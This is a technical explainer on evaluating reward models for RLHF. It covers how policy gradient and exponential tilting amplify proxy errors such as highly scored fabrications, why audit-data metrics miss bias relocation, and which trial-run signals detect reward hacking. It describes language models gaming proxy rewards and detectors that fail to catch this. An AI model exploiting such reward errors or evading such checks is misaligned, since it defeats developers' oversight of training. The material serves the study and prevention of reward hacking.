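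The developer can't tell from either figure where optimisation will lead. Suppose a second proxy scores evasion and fabrication correctly but swaps the scores of the brief and full correct answers. It gets five of the six pairs right, but only 52% of the randomly drawn pairs, because these often consist of the two correct answers. The original proxy gets far more of the drawn pairs right. Yet the tilt on the second proxy, however strong, never lowers the average true reward by more than 0.08, while the tilt on the original eventually lowers it by 3.08.

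Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of an error. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward models that order every pair identically can still produce different policies, because the result of training with a KL penalty depends on the sizes of the scores.

### Which answers policy gradient makes more likely

Most reinforcement learning for chatbots uses policy gradient methods, such as PPO, GRPO and RLOO. They draw answers from the current policy and adjust the network so that answers with above-average scores become more likely. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse a simple version with one prompt, exact gradients and very small steps. The policy gives answer y a probability proportional to exp(ℓ(y)), where ℓ(y) is the answer's logit. The logit is the inner product of a feature vector φ(y) and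 the policy's parameters. Write A(y) for the proxy advantage, which is r(y) minus the policy's current average proxy reward. Then

dℓ(y)/dt = π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + Σ π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩,

where the sum runs over all other answers z. The first term is the answer's own push, which is proportional to how often the policy already gives it. The second is spill-over from answers with similar features.

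The exponential tilt has no such dependence on probability. Each unit of β adds r(y) to the logit of y, whether the policy gives that answer half the time or once in a million. To compare the two, suppose that every answer has its own separate logit, so there is no spill-over and ‖φ(y)‖ = 1. For any change in the logits, the average true reward changes at the rate

Σ π(y) · A_J(y) · (rate of change of ℓ(y)),

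where A_J(y) is the true advantage, J(y) minus its current average. Putting in r(y) for the tilt gives Σ π · A · A_J, which is the covariance of J and r. Putting in π(y) · A(y) for policy gradient gives Σ π² · A · A_J.

| Answer | Proxy advantage | True advantage | Contribution under the tilt | Contribution under policy gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief correct | −0.15 | −0.08 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
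| Full correct | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.235 | 0.070 |
| Evasive | −1.15 | −1.08 | 0.236 | 0.045 |
| Fabricated | 3.85 | −3.08 | −0.119 | −0.001 |
| Total | | | 0.358 | 0.117 |

The two totals use different units, β and training time, so only the proportions are comparable. The fabrication cancels a quarter of the gain from the other answers under the tilt, but only 1% under policy gradient. The covariance test can therefore give a false alarm about policy gradient training. For example, when the fabrication scores 20, the covariance is negative but the policy gradient sum is +0.11, so the true reward would rise at first.

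This protection doesn't last. In a numerical solution of the equations for the original scores, with no KL penalty, the fabrication's share first falls from 1% to about 0.3%, because the full correct answer gains probability much faster. The average true reward rises from 1.08 to about 1.97. It is 1.93 at a KL radius of about 1, whereas the tilt has already lowered it to 0.54 at a radius of 0.86. But the fabrication still has the highest score, and its logit keeps rising. Its growth rate depends on its own share, so it accelerates, going from 5% of answers to 95% in roughly a twentieth of the training time that has passed by then.

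So for most of the run, a developer would see steadily better answers. When the fabrication is rarest, about three-quarters of samples of 100 answers would contain no fabrications. The covariance under the current policy turns negative at about that point, long before the collapse, but an estimate would show this only if the sample included a fabrication.

A KL penalty changes where training ends up. With separate logits, the penalised updates stop only at the tilt, so the tilt describes the result of long training and policy gradient describes the path to it. Developers often stop training well before that point. The tilt and policy gradient also use KL differently, which may help explain why PPO, GRPO and DPO all gained less than the tilt at the same radius.

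Spill-over can remove the protection. Suppose the feature vectors of the fabrication and the full correct answer have an inner product of 0.5, perhaps because both answers are long and detailed. Reinforcing the full answer then adds 0.13 to the growth rate of the fabrication's logit, more than three times the 0.04 from reinforcing the fabrication itself. This matters for chatbots because a long text almost never appears twice, so nearly all learning about an answer comes from similar answers.

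### Errors shared across prompts

Spill-over also happens between prompts, because one network answers all of them. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studies this in a task small enough that every probability can be computed exactly. A small transformer answers 64 multiplication questions, and for each question a faulty automatic checker accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer.

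Under the ideal tilt, two answers with the same score keep the same relative odds, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong can't change. Plain policy gradient doesn't preserve those odds. Even without shared weights, it favours whichever of two equally scored answers is already more common. With shared weights, an answer also becomes less likely on other questions when the checker rejects it on one, and more likely when the checker accepts it.

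Li and colleagues kept the checker's error rate fixed and varied how many questions had the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. After training, 2.5% were wrong when each wrong answer was accepted on only one question, and 16.0% when the same wrong answer was accepted on all 64. The 16.0% figure varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 5 points, and whether it rose or fell during training depended on the learning rate. At a learning rate three times higher, the share of wrong answers in the fully shared case rose by 60 points. When each question had its own parameters, the amount of sharing made almost no difference.

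They also compared two repairs to the checker. The true accuracy of the trained models differed by up to 38 percentage points depending on which errors the repair removed, even though both repairs removed the same number.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Shang and colleagues use their equation to sort reward errors by their effect on training.

An error usually does little harm if the wrong score is below the policy's starting average. Policy gradient never lowers the average proxy reward in this setting, so the answer's advantage stays negative and its own gradient term always pushes its probability down. In the example, the proxy could score the fabrication 0.5 instead of −2, above evasion, with little effect. An error that gives the best answer a low score is harmful, however, because the policy then moves away from the answer it should learn.

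An error on a very unlikely answer is also harmless for a while. Shang and colleagues prove that if two rewards differ only on a set of answers with a small enough starting probability, the policies trained on them stay close up to a chosen time T. The required probability shrinks exponentially with T. If feature vectors have length at most 1 and scores differ by at most 2, keeping the total variation distance between the policies below 0.05 requires a starting probability of about 2 in a million for T = 1 and 1 in 10 billion for T = 2. The theorem therefore does not rule out damage from a rare exploit later in training, as the collapse in the four-answer example illustrates.

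A proxy reward can do harm by scoring a bad answer above the best one. It can also do harm by giving a bad answer a middling score, if the policy initially produces that answer more often than the best one. The policy then moves toward the bad answer first and may take a long time to move away from it.

The same mechanism can make a proxy's errors beneficial. Suppose there is one best answer, one mediocre answer that the policy gives much more often, and some bad answers. Training on the true reward raises the mediocre answer's logit faster than the best answer's, because its higher probability outweighs its smaller advantage. The best answer becomes rarer as the policy concentrates on the mediocre one. The logit updates then become tiny, because the mediocre answer has almost no advantage over the average and the other answers have almost no probability. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre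 answer the lowest score, training moves directly to the best answer.

The theorem bounds the two training times in terms of q, the starting probability of the best answer. Under the true reward, getting close to the best possible average takes at least a constant times q^(−14/13). Under the faulty proxy, it takes at most a constant times 1/q. The gap between the two times grows without limit as q approaches zero, but the exponents are close, so the ratio of the bounds grows slowly. Making the best answer 1,000 times rarer multiplies that ratio by only 1.7.

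The proof assumes separate logits and starting probabilities within certain ranges. Shang and colleagues also show that the delay is longer when the features of the best and mediocre answers point in opposing directions. If the two answers are very similar, the mediocre one can help the policy reach the best one, and scoring it low may prevent the policy from ever getting there.

In the four-answer example, the same delay helps the developer. The proxy scores the fabrication highest and the common, full correct answer as mediocre. The policy stalls on the full answer for most of the run, as the developer wants.

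Shang and colleagues found this kind of stalling in real training too. They appended two instructions to each prompt, such as starting the response with a verb, and trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with the half-point reward. With the all-or-nothing reward, it learned both in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. For some other pairs of instructions, the half-point reward worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

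### Accuracy that accounts for harm

Shang and colleagues turned the classification into a new measure, harm-aware accuracy. It counts an example as correct if every rejected answer scores below either the preferred answer or the policy's average proxy reward on that prompt. A reversed pair therefore doesn't count as an error when the rejected answer scores too low for training to make it more likely. Computing the measure requires sampling a few answers from the policy for each prompt, and Shang and colleagues used ten. A weighted version gives less weight to examples whose answers the policy is unlikely to produce.

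The measure would count the errors in the four-answer example, because the fabrication's score of 5 is well above the average of 1.15. But it can leave out an error that matters. If a proxy scores the full correct answer 0 and the evasive one 0.2, both below the average, the reversal doesn't count, even though training will make the full answer rarer.

To test the measure, Shang and colleagues trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with RLOO, using 13 reward models for each and prompts from the public dataset UltraFeedback. They treated the scores of a separate reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward, and used them to judge the trained models and to label the better answer in each pair. They checked whether accuracy, measured before training, predicted the gain in true reward. The table gives the rank correlations across the 13 reward models, calculated from the published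 results. It also gives the regret, which is the percentage of the best available gain that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy.

| Language model | Correlation, ordinary accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Regret, ordinary accuracy | Regret, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | −0.11 | 0.40 | 18% | 0% |
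| OLMo 2, 1B | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3 base, 1.7B | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy helped on the two Llama models and made little difference on the others. With 13 reward models, a rank correlation has a standard error of nearly 0.3, so none of these correlations is clearly different from zero. On the Qwen model, the two measures were almost identical. This model had not been trained to follow instructions, so its own answers probably scored low and few rejected answers scored lower. Weighting by probability did not help consistently.

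Shang and colleagues saw similar trends with another dataset, another stand-in for the true reward, and a GPT model as judge. They conclude that robust evaluation is still an unsolved problem, partly because rankings carry little information about the true reward.

The clearest failure involved a 1.8-billion-parameter reward model from the InternLM series. It ranked 82.8% of the pairs correctly, the sixth-best result of the 13. Training OLMo with it produced the largest gain of any reward model, 0.281. Training the small Llama model with it lowered the true reward by 1.945, while the other 12 reward models all raised it by between 0.35 and 0.46. The GPT judge preferred the trained Llama model's answers to the original model's only 0.9% of the time. No score that ignores the policy could have predicted such different results for the two models. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict them either,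 since it was 85.4% for OLMo and 85.0% for the small Llama model.

### Does accuracy predict the results of training?

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same preference data after flipping different fractions of the labels. Each in turn served as the true reward for the other nine, which gave 90 pairings. For each pairing, they optimised an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the proxy and on the true reward, and compared the gains in true reward. The proxy's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the result of this comparison under best-of-N and 0.61 under PPO without a KL penalty. Policies trained on similarly accurate proxies could end up with very different gains.

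Their theory shows when accuracy would be enough. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, accuracy on randomly drawn pairs is

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π,

where ρ is again the correlation between proxy and true reward, and π here is the number 3.14. An accuracy of 75% then means a correlation of 0.71, and half of any gain in proxy reward is real. In the experiments, some pairings fell well away from this curve. With one reward model as the true reward, the true reward hardly declined as best-of-N became stronger. With another, it declined for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy. Differences in the kind of error, which the noise model leaves out, could produce this pattern.

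*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Their accuracies on three standard benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point. An 8-billion-parameter model kept improving when it was trained with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but its performance collapsed when RRM-32B was the judge. The proxy reward rose steadily in both cases.

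Lai and colleagues then asked Gemini 3 Pro whether the stated reasons for correct choices matched a reference explanation. On the three benchmarks, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 37–62% of its correct choices, compared with 20–40% for Qwen3-14B. A judge that prefers the better answer because it has bullet points gets the pair right, but it will also reward bullet points in a bad answer. This is a plausible explanation for the collapse, but comparing two judges can't rule out others.

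*RewardBench 2* (2025) contains a similar warning. In one comparison, nine reward models had benchmark scores ranging from 49.8 to 68.5, but the models trained with them using PPO all scored between 59.5 and 60.7.

However, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that accuracy and similarly fine-grained measures best predicted people's preferences among the trained models. Its benchmark had a correlation of 0.77 with those preferences. In *RoboReward* (2026), which trained simulated robots, reward models with a smaller average error also produced better policies. Accuracy seems useful for separating good reward models from poor ones, but much less useful for choosing between good ones or detecting the occasional disaster.

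### Measures limited to the top scores

Optimisation favours high scores, so a developer might check agreement only among the highest-scoring answers. Wen and colleagues found some support for this under PPO, where accuracy predicted results best when the preferred answers in the test pairs ranked high by true reward and the rejected ones ranked in the middle. Under best-of-N, pairs from the middle and lower ranks were more informative. A measure based on picking the best of five answers predicted results no better than accuracy on the same answers, with correlations of 0.67 for both under PPO, and 0.67 against 0.66 under best-of-N.

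Agreement@Top-10%, used in *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), is the overlap between the tenth of answers that each of two rewards scores highest. *IR³* tries to reconstruct the reward behind a trained model by comparing the model's answers with those it gave before training. For five known reward models, the overlap between the known and reconstructed rewards was 89–93%, and the policies trained on the reconstructed rewards came closest to the originals where the overlap was highest. But ordinary accuracy and rank correlation put the five cases in the same order, so the top-tenth measure added nothing there. The comparison was also between two reward models, and nobody has shown that the measure predicts how far a proxy will diverge from human judgement.

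The fraction of top-scoring answers to examine depends on the planned optimisation. In the four-answer example, the proxy's top tenth consists of all the fabrications and some of the full correct answers. If the developer breaks ties the same way for both rewards, it overlaps with the true top tenth by 90%, and its average true reward is 1.6, compared with 1.08 overall. The proxy's top 1% has no overlap with the true top 1%, and its average true reward is −2. The tail excess that Gui and colleagues measured for the top eighth is negative here only for fractions smaller than about 4.3%, or one answer in 23. That is close to N = 26, where best-of-N brings the true reward back to its starting value. A developer planning to use best-of-N should therefore examine roughly the top 1/N of scores. Estimating this well takes many times N answers per prompt.

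## When the audit data are not the policy's own answers

Developers often repair a proxy reward after finding a bias in it. If a reward model favours long answers, they may subtract a length penalty and check the result on a benchmark. Other models usually wrote the benchmark's answers, so these audit data may differ from anything the developer's own policy produces. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on audit data can reliably distinguish a repair that worked from one that moved the bias elsewhere or made answers worse.

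### Removing a feature from the proxy

A feature is a number attached to an answer, such as its length or its stated confidence. To measure how much a proxy r depends on the features φ₁, …, φ_K, Lamparth and colleagues fit a linear regression on the audit data:

r = g₁φ₁ + … + g_Kφ_K + e,

where the coefficients make the average of e² as small as possible. The coefficient g₁ is the linear reliance of r on φ₁. The standard correction subtracts that feature's term:

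r′ = r − g₁φ₁.

Repeating the regression on r′ gives a reliance of exactly zero on φ₁ and leaves the other coefficients unchanged, because r′ is the sum of the remaining terms and the same e. The correction therefore always passes this test on the data used to estimate g₁.

The best-fitting coefficients can differ on other data. Suppose that in the four-answer example the full correct answer is three paragraphs long and the others are one paragraph. A benchmark contains the brief, full and evasive answers in equal numbers and no fabrications. On this benchmark, proxy reward rises by an average of 0.75 points per extra paragraph, so the developer subtracts 0.75 points per paragraph. Up to a constant, the brief, full, evasive and fabricated answers now score 1, 0.5, 0 and 5.

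Regressing the corrected proxy on length gives a slope of zero on the benchmark, −0.14 on the reference policy's answers, and −0.38 on the answers of a policy that optimises the corrected proxy at β = 0.5. The correction has replaced a bias towards long answers with a bias towards short ones, because the benchmark contained no fabrications, which are short and score highly.

| Policy | Full correct | Fabricated | Average true reward |
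|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30% | 1% | 1.08 |
| Tilt on the original proxy, β = 0.5 | 42% | 6% | 1.13 |
| Tilt on the corrected proxy, β = 0.5 | 25% | 8% | 0.89 |

If the proxy is exactly linear in the listed features, the reliance on φ₁ is zero on every set of answers. Even then, optimisation can change φ₁. For example, answers can keep getting longer after a length correction if the proxy rewards thoroughness and thorough answers are longer.

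### What a correction can do

Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by comparing two policies, one optimised on r and one on r′ at the same strength. They check whether the policies differ in average true reward and in the average of any other spurious feature. A feature is spurious if, on the audit data, the average true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other features are known.

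| Average true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
| Stays the same | No effect | Relocation (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Relocation (harmful) |

They call relocation "reward bias substitution". The definition includes any change in another bias, even a decline, although the name suggests an increase. The classification also ignores changes in features that carry some real information about quality, so it can miss side effects on features such as length, which is partly a bias and partly a sign of a complete answer.

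Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much, or because the feature was informative and the developer should have kept it. To tell these apart, Lamparth and colleagues suggest subtracting a fraction of g₁φ₁ and looking for a fraction that beats the original proxy. In the example, subtracting half the length term gives an average true reward of 1.00 at β = 0.5, and every fraction does worse than no correction. Length was informative here because the long answer was the best one.

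### Why audit scores can't separate the outcomes

In the example, the corrected proxy scores the brief answer above the full one, so its ranking accuracy on the benchmark falls from 100% to 67%. That drop is a warning, but Lamparth and colleagues show that such a warning does not always appear.

Their proof uses three features that are independent standard normal variables on the audit data. The true reward is J = φ₃, the proxy is r = φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃, and the correction removes φ₁, leaving r′ = φ₂ + φ₃. The proof keeps all of this fixed and varies only the reference policy. Under each reference policy, the features are still normal with variance 1, but φ₁ may be correlated with φ₂ or φ₃.

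As in the jointly Gaussian case above, a tilt changes any feature's average by exactly β times its covariance with the proxy. Replacing r by r′ therefore changes the average of φ₂ by −β · Cov₀(φ₁, φ₂) and the average true reward by −β · Cov₀(φ₁, φ₃).

| Correlation of φ₁ and φ₂ | Correlation of φ₁ and φ₃ | Change in φ₂ | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5β | Success |
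| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5β | +0.5β | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5β | −0.1β | Relocation (harmful) |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5β | Overcorrection |

The audit data, both proxies and the true reward are identical in the four cases, so any score computed from them is identical too, including ranking accuracy, correlation with the true reward and linear reliance. Adding features or test answers to the benchmark doesn't help if the score still depends only on the audit data.

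In the row labelled as relocation, the other spurious feature, φ₂, declines, and few developers would call that moving the bias. Changing the correlation from 0.5 to −0.5 makes φ₂ rise by 0.5β instead, and the proof still works.

The theorem depends on letting the reference policy differ from the audit distribution. That matches ordinary practice, since developers use one benchmark to choose a reward model for many starting policies. It also fits the case of the InternLM reward model that improved OLMo but ruined a small Llama model. But the theorem shows only that four such policies exist, not that benchmark scores are usually uninformative.

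A companion theorem states that adding the answers of both optimised policies to the audit data is enough to identify the outcome. This follows easily because the outcomes are defined by averages over those answers. The theorem assumes that the developer knows the true reward and has a complete list of spurious features. Comparing averages can also miss a change that doesn't affect the average, such as some answers becoming very short and others very long.

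The choice of audit data can also change the correction. Lamparth and colleagues add φ₁² to the proxy, so that its slope in φ₁ varies. When φ₁ averages 0 in the audit data, the estimated reliance is 1.00, and removing it lowers the true reward. When φ₁ averages −1.5, the estimate is −1.40, and removing it raises the true reward. The proxy, reference policy and optimisation strength are the same in both cases.

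### Using the reference policy's own answers

The first theorem does not apply to the covariance test, because the test samples from the reference policy. In the four Gaussian cases, the covariances with r and r′ under that policy give the right outcome at every β. In the four-answer example, the covariance of the corrected proxy with the true reward is +0.17 on the benchmark but −0.06 under the reference policy, so the test correctly predicts that optimising the corrected proxy lowers the true reward from the start. The sample must include fabrications to give this result, because without them the covariance is about +0.08.

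For small β, subtracting g₁φ₁ from any proxy changes the average of another feature φ₂ by about −βg₁ · Cov₀(φ₁, φ₂). A developer can therefore predict the side effects of a length penalty by measuring which behaviours are more common in short answers. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers from eight models to people who described a conflict and whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, answers that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than answers that didn't. Penalising length in models like these could therefore encourage endorsement.

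Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their impossibility result does not hold when the audit data come from the reference policy and β is known. In that case, reweighting each answer by exp(βr) and by exp(βr′) estimates every average that defines the outcomes. They warn that the estimate is unreliable when optimisation favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives, as with the missing fabrications.

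The scale of the scores is a separate problem because it affects the tilt but not ranking accuracy or the sign of a covariance. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores and can even increase it. Suppose r = 0.5φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃, where each feature has variance 1, φ₁ has correlations of −0.6 with φ₂ and −0.4 with φ₃, and the other two are uncorrelated. The variance of r is 1.25. Removing φ₁ raises it to 2, so for normal scores the same β gives a KL radius 60% larger. A developer who compares the two proxies at the same β can mistake stronger optimisation for an effect of removing the feature.

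Lamparth and colleagues therefore recommend either rescaling the corrected proxy to its original spread or reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after. Rescaling in advance may not be enough, because some PPO implementations divide each batch of rewards by its standard deviation. The effective strength then depends on the answers the policy gives during training.

### A length penalty that reduced accuracy

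To see whether a correction can shift a bias in real training, Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO on prompts from UltraFeedback. The proxy was the score from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model, minus λ points for every 100 tokens in the answer. They used λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds each, and trained for 600 steps.

They then asked each model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and, for each answer, the probability that it was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, to check general ability. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a model gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

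| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but at λ = 8 the model was wrong more often and more confident. Training without the penalty changed neither accuracy nor confidence, so the penalty caused both changes. A developer who looked only at length and MMLU would have called the correction a success. How often the model gave in when a user challenged a correct answer did not change significantly.

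Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful relocation, from length to confidence. They argue that models hedge when they are unsure, hedging takes words, and reward models already prefer confident answers. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the policy's scores depended more on confidence than before. Average confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the new overconfidence comes from the additional mistakes. The results also fit overcorrection, in which the penalty simply damaged the answers.

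The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52, and most changes at λ = 4 were not clearly significant. The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one training dataset.

### Published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published length corrections on five reward models. The first, from Huang and colleagues (2025), fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. The second, from Fein and colleagues, finds a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, and removes it. In the re-test, a small Llama model wrote 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

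On AlpacaEval, a set of chat requests, the curve method reduced the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers pooled. But best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116, and its sign flipped for three of the five reward models. Judging the method by the pooled correlation is the same error as using a pooled covariance to predict what optimisation will do.

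The table gives the correlations within prompts on AlpacaEval. The win rates are adjusted for length and compare the answers chosen by the corrected reward model with those chosen by the original, so 50% means no change.

| Reward model | Correlation, original | After curve method | After activation method | Win rate, curve | Win rate, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
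| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

The activation method reduced the correlation for every reward model and improved the answers for four of them. Both methods made the answers worse for the Allen Institute's reward model, which already favoured shorter answers. The curve method also reduced how often this reward model picked correct solutions to school mathematics problems, from 71.5% to 67.9%.

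Most of these changes are small. The comparison may also favour the activation method, because Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers. They ran the curve method at a single standard setting, although Huang and colleagues had found that a stronger correction worked best on a benchmark. Nobody measured whether either correction changed confidence or sycophancy, so the drops in quality could be due to relocation or overcorrection.

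Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. For five, there was evidence that true reward fell in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence came from the new tests. Another twelve reported better answers from the trained policy but didn't measure a full list of other biases. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the effect of the correction on the quality of the policy's answers. None measured confidence in the trained policy's answers. The survey shows that the evidence for success is incomplete, but it doesn't show that the corrections failed.

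### Short trial runs

The most direct way to get the missing evidence is to optimise a little and inspect the new answers. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising against the corrected reward model with best-of-N or a short PPO or GRPO run, on at least two reference policies of different origins. The developer then measures length, confidence and sycophancy in the new answers, and has an independent judge rate their quality.

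A trial run avoids the worst sampling problem in the earlier tests, because optimisation makes high-scoring exploits common enough to see. But the trial has to use the same type of optimisation as the planned run, at about the same strength. In the four-answer example, best-of-8 improves the answers but best-of-64 ruins them. To imitate a planned tilt, the developer can use a softer form of best-of-N that picks one of the draws with probability proportional to exp(βr), which converges to the tilt as the number of draws grows.

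Short training runs can also mislead by stopping too early. In the policy gradient calculation for the example, a run that ended before fabrication became dominant would have looked excellent.

*A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs* reports seven GRPO runs that trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Wordle, using proxies that gave too much credit for partly correct letters. None of the runs produced a policy with a higher proxy score and worse play, and several produced better players. In one of the strongest setups, a policy that exploited the proxy could earn about 1.2 points more per game than a fast solver, which earned about 2. Exploitation appeared during training but had disappeared by the final checkpoint, even in a run with no KL penalty. A trial run that ends without exploitation is therefore weak evidence that the proxy has no exploit.

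### Signals from a trial run

The most obvious warning sign is a proxy score that rises while the judge's score falls. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, looked for this on individual prompts, using policies about the size of GPT-2. Two judges, a Claude model and a GPT model, rated successive checkpoints' answers to the same 64 prompts. Under PPO with no KL penalty, the proxy rose and the Claude judge's score fell in 37 of 256 comparisons (14.5%). The rate was zero for DPO and for the reference models trained only on example answers.

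These counts need a baseline. In the same PPO runs, the proxy fell and the judge's score rose in 30 comparisons, both rose in 26, and both fell in 27. In the rest, at least one score stayed the same. If the two changes were unrelated, about 34 comparisons would show the warning sign, so the 37 observed are weak evidence of hacking. Abahana also reports that 38 of the 64 prompts showed the sign more than once over all the runs, but scattering the 127 total cases at random over the prompts would also give about 38. The data therefore don't show that hacking was concentrated on particular prompts, or that averaging over prompts concealed it. A developer could get a baseline of this kind by judging two sets of answers from the same checkpoint.

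Abahana also trained a model to predict the warning sign from measurements taken before each change, such as the earlier scores, the answer's length and the reward model's uncertainty. Its ROC-AUC was 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. It caught 79% of the cases, but only 17% of its alarms were correct. The test data came from the same prompts and training runs as the fitting data, so the result doesn't show that the model would work on a new run. Since the inputs included the judges' earlier scores, the model may partly have learned that high scores tend to fall.

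A different signal is whether proxy gains are concentrated on answers that the judge rejects. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen models of 2 to 32 billion parameters to answer or refuse questions about images. A much larger Qwen model judged which of the trained model's answers were reward hacking. The team compared the share of hacked answers overall with the share among answers whose proxy score was higher than that of the starting model's answer. By the definition of covariance,

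P(hacked | proxy rose) − P(hacked) = Cov(hacked, proxy rose) / P(proxy rose).

The difference is positive when hacked answers are more likely than others to have gained proxy reward.

With a reward that checked only the form of the output and favoured refusals, 42.6% of the 2-billion-parameter model's answers were hacked, and the share was higher among those that had gained proxy reward. Yao and colleagues conclude that training actively created failures, but the comparison can't establish this because the same inequality can hold without any training. In the four-answer example, if we draw two answers independently from the reference policy and count fabrication as hacking, only 1% of the second answers are fabricated, but 3.2% of those that score higher than the first are. The comparison is useful for detecting that the proxy overrates fabrications, but it doesn't show whether training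 made them more common. To find that out, the developer must also judge the starting model's answers.

The signal also doesn't track average quality. When the reward checked answers against a reference, the hacked share was still higher among answers that had gained proxy reward, at both 2 and 32 billion parameters, but the judge rated the trained models' answers slightly better on average than the starting models'. When the reward checked only form, the judge labelled only 18.3% of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers as hacked but rated 54.9% of them worse than the starting model's. A trial run should report both the hacked share and the quality ratings.

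Other signals can be computed without judging every answer. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that detects answers unlike those of the reference policy. They train a reward model to compress each answer into a short list of numbers that keeps the information needed to predict preferences. They then fit a multivariate normal distribution to these numbers for the reference policy's answers and measure how far each new answer lies from its centre, allowing for the spread in each direction (the Mahalanobis distance). If the normal model is right, the squared distance follows a known distribution, so each answer gets a p-value. The signal is the share of answers with a p-value below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.01, that share should be about 1% before training.

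Miao and colleagues report that answers GPT-4 had identified as hacked were consistently outliers, across four language models and 15 datasets. Outlier detection doesn't need the reference sample to contain the exploit. In the four-answer example, measured on the proxy score alone, the fabrication lies 4.9 standard deviations from the average, or 5.6 if the sample contains no fabrications. But evasion lies only 1.5 standard deviations away, so if training made this common fault much more frequent, the method wouldn't detect it. The method could also flag a useful new behaviour. And if the reward model compresses a fabrication and a correct answer into similar numbers, the fabrication won't stand out.

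Off-policy evaluation estimates a new policy's true reward from the old policy's logged answers, weighting each answer by π(y)/π₀(y). It provides another warning sign, a low effective sample fraction, which Choi and colleagues also use to check a planned tilt. In the Wordle experiment, these weights could be computed exactly because the model chose from only 156 words. The policies trained with GRPO had not exploited the proxy, so the author trained others to imitate a scripted player that did. The best of these solved 64.5% of games, up from 53%, but took longer, and a score that rewarded speed fell from 0.245 to 0.207.

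The effective fraction was 0.00 for every hacking policy tested, but it was only 0.03 for the best honestly improved policy, also too low for a reliable estimate. The author tried six diagnostics against a harmless policy whose weights varied as much as a hacker's, and none was specific to hacking. A simpler measure, the share of the new policy's moves that the old policy almost never made, looked better. It was at most 5% for harmless policies, 12% for a policy that was merely bad, and 15–16% for hackers. These results come from one random seed, and the author presents the pattern as a candidate, not a detector. A low effective fraction is a good reason to collect and judge new answers, but it doesn't show that the new policy is worse.

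### Choosing the judge

Every signal that uses a judge fails if the judge makes the same mistakes as the proxy, just as the covariance test fails when human raters share the proxy's bias. Yao and colleagues' judge came from the same family of models as the policies it judged, so it may share some of their errors. Abahana's judges came from different companies but used the same one-line request to rate helpfulness from 1 to 10. In the PPO runs with no KL penalty, their scores moved in opposite directions in 9.4% of comparisons. Such disagreement can expose an error only if the judges don't share it.

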